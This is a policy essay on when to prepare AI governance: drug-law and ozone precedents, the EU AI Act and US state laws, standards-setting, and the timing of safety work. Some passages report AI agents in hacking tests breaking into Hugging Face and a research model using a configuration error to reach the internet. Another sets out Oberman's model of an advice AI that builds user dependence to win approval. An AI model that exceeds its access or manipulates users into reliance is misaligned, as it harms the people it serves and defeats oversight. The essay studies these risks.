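The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used her authority under the 1938 law to withhold approval since 1960 while she kept asking for better evidence.

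Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices in 1959, and the investigation led to a drug bill that his colleagues badly weakened. In July 1962, a newspaper reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide. Within three months Congress had passed a much stronger version of the bill. Its best-known rule requires companies to prove that a drug works. That rule had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but harmed people. Kefauver had wanted proof of effectiveness for other reasons, and the disaster allowed him to get it.

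Both cases support Friedman, though in each the preparation didn't fully match the crisis. In 1938 the people who had prepared lacked the rule they needed most, and in 1962 they had a good rule for a different problem. Thalidomide also shows that a choice made too late for one disaster can help prepare for the next.

### Rules before any accident

In the 1970s, biologists tried to set precautions for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before an accident happened. In 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health,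 which funded much of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in the late 1970s as research continued without an accident.

The choice to set guidelines for recombinant DNA research came early, before anyone relied on the technology for anything. The first medicine made with it, human insulin, went on sale in 1982. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The field was small, a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding, and few of the scientists had customers to lose by waiting. Congress considered several bills to put the rules into law and passed none.

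It is also hard to say how much the rules achieved. No disaster happened, which might be because the precautions worked or because the experiments were safer than people had feared. Many of the biologists later concluded that the experiments had been safer. Anyone who prevents a slow failure will face the same doubt, and will have to justify the precautions without a disaster to point to.

Ozone depletion is closer to a slow failure. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but not to cut CFC use. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica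 was falling steeply every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The Montreal Protocol came late relative to the adoption of CFCs, which refrigerators had used since the 1930s. It still came before a crisis in the sense used here, because nobody could point to a person whom the ozone hole had harmed, and scientists hadn't yet settled what caused it. Historians disagree about how much the hole influenced the talks. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that delegates had deliberately ignored it because nobody could explain it. The Vienna Convention certainly helped, because it had given governments a forum and a commitment to keep negotiating.

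Two features of the Montreal Protocol would be useful against a slow failure. First, its members had to review the science at least every four years, and they could tighten the agreed cuts without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. Second, the Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so no country could attract the business by refusing to sign, as some countries do in Critch's Production Web.

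### AI laws written in advance

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by use, with the strictest duties for areas such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those as chatbots spread. Like the American drug bill of 1933, the early draft gave legislators something to amend but lacked a part that later seemed essential. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and its timetable allowed the Commission to fine them from August 2026. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses.

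California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics for advice.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's leaders, had helped write Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). The brief warned that hurried rules could miss the risk they were meant to address or conflict with other goals. A licensing agency, for instance, might take years to set up and leave the market to a few rich companies. The brief recommended that governments learn first, through reports of harmful incidents and third-party audits under government oversight.

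California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating it down to something close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

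California and New York legislated without a disaster, which counts against a strict reading of Friedman. Kingdon's theory allows for this, since ChatGPT had caught officials' attention without doing much harm. But the laws the two states passed were mild. SB 53 left out the stronger parts of SB 1047, including outside audits. The early bills were most useful for working out which duties legislators and companies could accept.

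### What happened after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well because it was sudden and unusual, it suggested that worse could follow, and the public and officials heard about it at about the same time.

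OpenAI responded first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in 2023.

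Earlier groundwork helped here. OpenAI had written a framework in calmer times setting out what it would treat as too dangerous, so it didn't have to invent a threshold while its rivals were catching up. But OpenAI also interprets the framework and can rewrite it.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and it repaired the flaws they found. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but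 the two groups hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The groups' access was also a form of early preparation, though it depended on OpenAI's consent.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could use much older powers. News of its investigation into the AI industry broke on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company and set no public date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).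 Infobae traces the investigation to the incidents reported since July, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

Congress gave the FTC its power over deceptive practices in 1938, the same year as the drug law, without AI in mind. The investigation therefore supports a version of the upstream view that the view's supporters rarely stress, in which the best preparation is a general law and an agency that can demand documents. This approach is weak in a slow failure because the FTC looks for harm to consumers, and consumers may be well satisfied while their society fails.

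Infobae also describes an order from President Trump's AI task force that companies report safety incidents immediately. The White House was adopting an existing idea, since Stanford's researchers had recommended incident reports in 2023 and California already required them for serious cases.

The White House accord of 29 September used similar ideas. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it and agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors enforce repairs. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

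On 3 December, officials and companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate in 2023 for safety standards, independent audits and an agency to license developers. The accord includes standards and audits but no agency. People had prepared a range of ideas, and the administration and the companies chose the ones they could accept. Friedman's remark doesn't address who chooses. An accord can also make a law less likely, because officials can now answer demands for one by pointing to the accord. But a White House group is due to report on the risks and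 opportunities of AI around the beginning of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Also in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

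American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But much remained undone when the leaders met in Shenzhen. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line.

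The Cold War suggests that such channels usually come late. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that arms control also began in earnest only after the arms race had made deterrence unstable. They think it may be too soon for arms control on AI and point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. The incident channel is one such measure. It responds to a warning shot, but it also prepares for something worse, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) hoped in *Before the first AI crisis*, where they wanted the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

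The responses came fastest where a tool already existed. OpenAI had a threshold and paused within weeks, and the FTC could demand documents right away under an old statute. The joint guardrails had no text to start from and still haven't been written. But almost all of this activity concerns AI systems that break into places, deceive consumers or start wars, so a grocery wholesaler that has lost its last buyer could still satisfy every control in the accord.

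### What a standing body could do

In a slow failure, the useful work is routine and nobody is demanding it. Suppose the wholesaling industry had an institution with seats for the firms, the agriculture ministry, researchers and shoppers. Each year it could count the firms that can still order produce by hand, test a few by having them switch off their systems for a weekend, and publish the results. Its members could also agree in advance that if the count fell below, say, a fifth of firms, all the firms would start training buyers again. Since they would all pay for training at the same time, none would lose customers to a rival that didn't.

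Each group would bring something the others lack. Firms have the records, the ministry can compel a firm that refuses, and researchers can judge whether the results of a weekend's test are meaningful. Shoppers have the most to lose from empty shelves and no share in the savings from machine ordering.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in 1998 that coordinates the internet's domain names, is a working example outside AI. Businesses, engineers, user groups and governments take part, and since 2016 they have been able to reject its budget and remove its board by acting together. ICANN's power comes from contracts with companies that sell or manage domain names, which can lose the right to sell or manage them if they don't follow its rules.

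In April 2020 ICANN stopped a private equity firm from buying the organisation that runs the .org domain, which many charities use. Charities had protested, and California's attorney general had written to object. ICANN could act before the buyer was able to raise prices or cause other harm because an existing contract required ICANN's consent to the sale.

ICANN's power has limits that matter for AI. Everyone on the internet needs the same list of names, so a company that ICANN excludes is in serious trouble, but an AI company that leaves a voluntary body loses nothing comparable. ICANN is also funded mainly by fees from the industry it oversees and has no authority over what people publish. It is slow too. It took applications for new domain endings in 2012 and planned the next round for 2026.

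AI already has a weaker counterpart to ICANN. California's Department of Technology has held multi-stakeholder workshops on the state's frontier AI law, and Stanford HAI lists a paper of recommendations that two academics wrote for the workshops in September 2026. Participants advise the department, which makes the decisions. An AI institution with ICANN's kind of power would need to control something developers can't do without, such as access to advanced chips or permission to sell to governments.

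### Promises that people take back

A sceptic can object that early commitments last only until they become hard to keep. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

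A pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close, so the new version removes the pledge in the case where competition would test it. The change is defensible, because if a careful company stops and the others continue, the leading models will come from less careful companies. But this was equally true in 2023, and people who had counted on the pledge as preparation no longer have it.

Governments do the same. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

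The objection is strong against voluntary pledges and weaker against other commitments, because these differ in how hard they are to leave. A company can change its own policy by publishing a new version. To repeal a law, opponents need a majority in the legislature, and they usually meet resistance from people who have come to depend on it. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 have lasted partly for that reason. A pharmaceutical company that has spent years proving that its drug works has little wish to see a rival sell an untested one. Lock-in can protect a safeguard as well as a danger, and Arthur's argument about early advantages then favours whoever sets up the safeguard first. (It protects bad rules just as well.)

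Even a commitment that companies can abandon may be useful if they have to abandon it openly. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still drop a promise, but legislators would learn when voluntary promises had stopped working.

### If no warning shot comes

The more serious objection is that a slow failure may never produce a focusing event. Unlike the events Birkland describes, it harms everyone a little, and the public and the government don't learn of it together on a single day. Friedman's method of preparing early and deciding late would then leave people with good draft laws but no event that prompts legislators to pass them.

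*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that visible crises make slow ones worse. AI systems that select information to hold attention favor sudden, emotional events. Officials respond to those events because the public rewards them for it. Experts on long-term problems spend their time on emergencies or leave, and with fewer experts, the institution hands more decisions to AI.

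In the model behind this argument, an institution that delegates every decision loses 8 per cent of its human decision-making capacity a year, and one that delegates less loses proportionately less. Either loses another 9 per cent in any year when it doesn't use that capacity. A ministry that delegates all its decisions and doesn't use its skills therefore loses 17 per cent a year, and more than half in four years. A ministry that delegates half its decisions and keeps practising loses 4 per cent a year, and takes about seventeen years to lose half.

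In the simulations, institutions take about 18 years to reach the point where they can't recover by normal means. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions, or rules that reserve attention for the most important problems, delay this to about 25 years. Separate budgets for prevention, which politicians can't spend on emergencies and can change only with a large majority, delay it to about 38 years.

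These figures deserve little trust because they come from one researcher's workshop paper, and the rates behind them rest on loosely related studies, including one on short-term memory for words. The argument about attention is better than the numbers, and it includes a useful warning for anyone designing an institution. A complaints channel can make people more comfortable with delegation even if complaints almost never succeed, and an audit could have the same effect.

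The historical cases count against the claim that crises always crowd out prevention. The deaths of 1937 led to the FDA power that Kelsey used in 1960, so an emergency produced a preventive institution that still worked a generation later. Supporters of the 1962 law also used one kind of disaster to pass a rule about something else, and people who worry about slow failure could try the same with the events of 2026. For example, while companies are hiring auditors to check whether their models break into other systems, a legislature could have the auditors also record which decisions the companies' customers can still make without AI. Someone would need to have the proposal ready, and it would have to be politically possible.

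The ozone hole suggests that a measurement can sometimes prompt action as a disaster would. In 1985, a graph alarmed people. The British Antarctic Survey could draw it because its staff had been recording ozone at the same station since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to CFCs. An American satellite had also recorded the low readings, but the software had marked them as probable errors.

It would be harder to persuade people to act on a measured decline in human influence than on ozone loss. Ozone loss threatened people with skin cancer, and chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs. A loss of influence may come with benefits such as cheaper groceries. The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose would still give people a reason for alarm, provided that someone starts recording them well before they show a decline. Antarctic ozone was recorded for almost thirty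 years before the record showed a loss.

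## Can standards be set before anyone knows what to standardise?

The Antarctic ozone record was useful partly because stations around the world measured ozone with the same kind of instrument, which the physicist Gordon Dobson had designed in the 1920s. Scientists had agreed how to measure ozone long before anyone knew it was in danger. On the upstream view, people should agree early about what AI systems must and must not do. This is more ambitious than agreeing on a measurement, and it is hard when nobody has yet seen the harm.

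### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied decisions about technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but he wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car, whose design and use people could have changed without much trouble in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

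Studying the technology for longer before using it may not help much. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that technologies keep changing early on, and that their effects become clear only once people use them widely and build them into social and economic life. This widespread adoption also makes any harm hard to remove.

Collingridge therefore agrees with the upstream view that human power over the outcome is greatest early. But he doubts that people can use that power to write good standards, because they may not yet know what to specify. In the grocery wholesaler's first year with forecasting software, a standard might have required forecasts accurate to within 5 per cent. The software could have met that standard every year, including the year the last buyer retired.

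A bad early standard can be worse than none. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", named after Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s. Kehoe worked for the makers of the lead additive in petrol, and his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. The industry could call its product safe as long as people's exposure stayed below that threshold.

Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma but ignore his advice for dealing with it. He advised people to keep alternatives available and to prefer technologies that they can correct cheaply, with low fixed costs and many small units instead of a few huge ones. He also wanted them to keep monitoring a technology after society had come to depend on it. People can follow this advice without having to predict the harm. But as Genus and Stirling point out, Collingridge never explained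 how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions against more powerful interests.

### Process, performance and measurement

The dilemma is worse for some standards than for others. A process standard specifies how an organisation must work. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, which requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, keep records and review the results. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management and sets no limit on what a model may do.

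A performance standard specifies a result. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers cars that can keep themselves in a lane. If such a car signals the driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop, which a tester can check with a stopwatch.

A measurement standard specifies how to obtain a number, but not which number is good enough. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether an AI model has solved each one.

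Performance standards require the most knowledge in advance. Regulators could write one for self-steering cars because everyone already knew what a crash was. A process standard requires much less, but a company can follow it and still train its systems on the wrong proxy objective. Measurement can also start early, as it did with ozone, but measurements of AI can quickly stop being useful.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after paying programmers to remove bad problems from an older test. Its best model at the time solved about a third of the problems. By February 2026 the best models were solving about 80 per cent, and OpenAI announced that the test no longer measured progress in coding. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.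 A model that solved every problem properly might therefore have scored only about 84 per cent. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could have reflected memorisation.

SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as a measure of the best models, even though its makers had checked it carefully. OpenAI then recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and within the year it was auditing that one too. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. If legislators had written a SWE-bench Verified score into the Act, it would have meant little by the time companies had to comply. A standard for how to write, renew and audit such tests would last longer than any fixed list of problems.

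### How Europe missed its dates

The AI Act sets general duties for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows these European standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it complies with the parts of the law they cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee they founded in 2021.

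The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, but the committee missed that date. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two organisations were taking by October. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final formal vote. Any comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. The new target was the last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to start on 2 August that year. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the fast track could undermine consensus.

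Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were numerous and complex, the committee was one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards, and some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. The lack of precedents is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The size of the committee is a different problem, because people want wide participation in multi-stakeholder institutions. CEN and CENELEC gained speed partly by giving most participants less say.

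The standards were late, and the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It was the second deadline the Commission had missed, as Digital Watch reported in *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and several member states still hadn't chosen the bodies that would enforce the law.

The EU then postponed the duties themselves. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the late standards were one reason compliance was harder than expected. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

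The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, with these dates as the latest possible. The final law has only the fixed dates. A conditional start would have spared companies from complying with duties they couldn't interpret. It would also have given the people writing the standards, including industry representatives, some influence over when the law began.

The delay may have lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could sell hiring software in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it left the design largely unchanged. Because the standards were late, rules that were chosen early will come too late for customers who buy such systems during the extra 16 months.

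From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems whose makers haven't taken reasonable precautions against it. Legislators deliberately added this ban late, after such systems were widely used. They could agree on it quickly because the harm was obvious, while the duties they had written in advance still lacked technical details.

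CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. It sets out how developers of high-risk AI should run a quality management system, including documentation and control over a system's whole life. It is therefore a process standard, the kind that requires the least knowledge of what will go wrong. It belongs to a planned set that also covers risk management, cybersecurity and logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's duties, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026).

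### A faster code and an early start on agents

The EU moved faster on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts worked with about a thousand participants to draft a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

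The code avoids part of the dilemma by leaving many decisions open. Developers of the most advanced models must write their own safety framework, define levels of risk by what a model can do, and reassess the framework at least once a year. The code also requires them to consider loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition fits a sudden failure much better than a slow one. The wholesaler's directors, for example, can still shut down their ordering system, but they would then have nobody who knows how to do the buying.

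The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for AI agents in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines, support for shared protocols, and research on how an agent can prove its identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April. This was still fairly early, since most companies had handed little authority to agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions that by taking part early they might shape the standards before the standards affected purchasing requirements and regulators' decisions, though companies that want weak standards can take part early too.

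Early standards for agents could also speed up a slow failure. A reliable way to identify agents would help investigators find out which one had placed an order or broken into a server. But shared protocols also make it easier for one company's agents to deal with another's, and NIST says it wants agents to be widely adopted. In Critch's story, the Production Web forms when automated companies learn to trade with one another without people, which a good protocol would help them do.

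### A check that passes while reliance grows

Better tests at launch would still leave a gap. In August 2026 the mathematician Adam Oberman published a model of a person who consults an AI system that can only give advice. In the model, described in Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), the person follows the advice some fraction of the time, written ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, the fraction changes:

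next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

The system's reward is the person's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more dependent. In Oberman's example, the person starts with no reliance, and reliance never fades. The less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises ε by 0.01. People who rely on the system more also approve of it more, so approval is 0.01 higher in every later round. Each round's reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before.

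Building dependence in the first round is worthwhile if the later gains exceed the cost:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) > 0.1

With 14 later rounds the left side is 0.097, and with 15 it is 0.102. The system therefore does best to give only helpful answers in a session of 15 rounds, but to start by building dependence in a session of 16. If the relationship has no fixed end, the system does best to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time. If it values each round only 1 per cent less than the one before, it continues until the person follows its advice about 90 per cent of the time.

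An evaluator who measures reliance at launch will find none. Checking each message won't help either, because no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than the current ε allows. Oberman proves that a reliance check at launch that ignores how long the relationship will last can't guarantee any useful limit on the eventual loss. With the same reward, a system can have no incentive to build dependence in short test sessions and a strong one in daily use.

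In the model, a cap on ε that the system can't influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Erasing the system's influence often enough, for example by wiping its memory, also helps because the system then never gains by building dependence. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed or restores skills lost through disuse, and both sacrifice some useful help. Oberman adds that the officials who would enforce a cap across a whole society are users too.

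He describes the equation for reliance as a caricature. The person in the model can obey the advice or ignore it, but can't use it to come up with a better plan, as a sensible person often would. The result about building dependence also assumes a system that plans many rounds ahead to win approval, which current chatbots may not do. The point about launch checks needs much weaker assumptions. The wholesaler's buyers came to accept nearly every forecast just because the forecasts were good, and a test on the first day couldn't have measured that later reliance either.

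### Standards that change with use

A rule can be written to take effect only when a measurement reaches a certain level. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability works this way. The AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a number the Commission can change. People can agree on such a rule before it requires anything of them, without knowing when it will apply.

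Capability triggers suit sudden dangers, such as hacking or help with making weapons, where much of the risk comes from what the model can do. They would probably miss a slow loss of control, which depends more on how people use the model. The wholesaler could move from advice to automatic ordering without changing the model. A trigger based on reliance, such as one that applies when too few firms can still order by hand, could detect this kind of change.

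Scheduled review, like that in the Montreal Protocol, is better suited to slow harm because it happens even when there has been no alarm. But reviewers who compare each year with the last may see only small changes and approve them all. They also need a baseline from before the system was adopted, and figures that the system didn't produce.

The value of an expiry date depends on whether it applies to a safeguard or a permission. When a safeguard expires, its supporters have to win the argument again, perhaps against a much richer industry, whereas when a permission expires, whoever wants to keep it has to make the case. Under long-standing EU rules, a new medicine's licence first lasts five years, after which regulators reassess its benefits and risks. A ministry's permission to let AI decide benefit claims could likewise expire unless its staff showed that they could still decide a sample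 of claims without AI.

The period would have to be short. If skills fade anywhere near as fast as in the *Policy myopia* model, officials who reviewed the permission after five years might have to renew it because nobody could do the work. Automatic renewal would also defeat the purpose of a time limit on permission to delegate, though it is sensible for powers that keep rules current. The Omnibus uses it for the Commission's powers to update parts of the AI Act, which continue for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

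Reporting standards can cover both sudden and slow failures, depending on what companies have to report. Stanford HAI favoured reports of harmful incidents partly because only a few companies know the risks of their models, so legislators depend on them for advice. Incident reports work for break-ins and other sudden failures. A slow failure may involve no incident, so companies would have to report routine figures, such as the share of decisions that no person approved and how often people overruled the system.

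Those figures can be ambiguous. If the wholesaler's buyers overrule fewer orders, the system may have improved or the buyers may have stopped looking. To check whether screeners are paying attention, airport security uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. The wholesaler could similarly plant absurd orders, such as ninety tonnes of strawberries for a small town, and count how many the buyers catch. Repeating the test every month would show their attention declining, which a check at launch can't do.

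Standards for reversibility come closest to Collingridge's own advice. They could require an organisation to work without its AI system for a weekend each year, keep its records in a form that another supplier could use, or retain enough people who know the job. Aviation already has similar rules. American pilots generally must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover control of an aircraft. Autopilots had been common for decades by then, but airlines still employed thousands of people who could fly without them.

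A reversibility standard can catch a slow loss of control even if nobody has worked out what the harm will be. Complying costs money every year, so the standard would have to apply to the whole industry. It does much less against sudden dangers. Still being able to order lettuce by hand doesn't protect a wholesaler from an AI agent that breaks into its bank account.

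## How should effort be divided between early and late work?

A wholesaler that keeps buyers in practice has to pay their wages every year, and a government that enforces a rule requiring this has fewer inspectors for everything else. The upstream view's third claim, that effort should go into early tasks now, is about how to divide limited money and staff. It could be false even if every early task were worth doing, because some of them can wait without much harm.

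### What gains from being early

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when people should do different kinds of work on dangers that may be decades away. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would reduce it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She would have achieved more by starting later if it turned out that another part of AI mattered more, that policy would have helped more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

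Four other effects favour early work:

- Course setting. If people are heading in the wrong direction, they lose less by finding out sooner.
- Self-improvement. A student who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than one who takes it at 50.
- Growth. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research also has to happen in order, so hiring a crowd in the last year doesn't help. Ord was least sure of this effect, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

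Ord thought these effects could be large. Specific research done at the time might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. Money, trained people and political influence stay useful when plans change. He therefore advised spending the following decade mainly on building these up and choosing a direction, and leaving most research on particular risks until afterwards.

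Ord allowed exceptions for early research that is needed to find out whether a risk is real, or that gives a subject enough standing to attract more researchers. The philosopher William MacAskill, who attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the impact of early work on misalignment was one reason he now works on preparing for AI. That early work may have had much of its effect by drawing people into the field, which would make it one of Ord's exceptions.

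The decade in Ord's advice ended in 2024, so on his schedule the balance should already be shifting towards specific work. His list covers effects on how much a person can achieve with an hour of work, but it leaves out that in a slow failure, the arrangement they want to change also becomes harder to change. The grocery wholesaler's directors would write a better rule about machine ordering in year eight than in year two, but by year eight they may be unable to follow it.

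A comparison made up for this report combines the two considerations. Suppose people would do a task *k* times as well if they waited, and there is a chance *w* that they would still be able to do it. Waiting is better if *k* × *w* is greater than 1. If *k* is 10, as in Ord's estimate for specific research, waiting is better if the chance of still being able to act is above 10 per cent. If waiting would bring no improvement, *k* is 1, and any risk of losing the opportunity is a reason to act now.

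### When nobody knows the deadline

Ord's advice is harder to follow if the danger might come much sooner than expected. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that this uncertainty strengthens the case for doing some specific work early, because only people working today can prepare for a danger that comes in five years, while many others will have a chance to prepare for one that comes in fifty.

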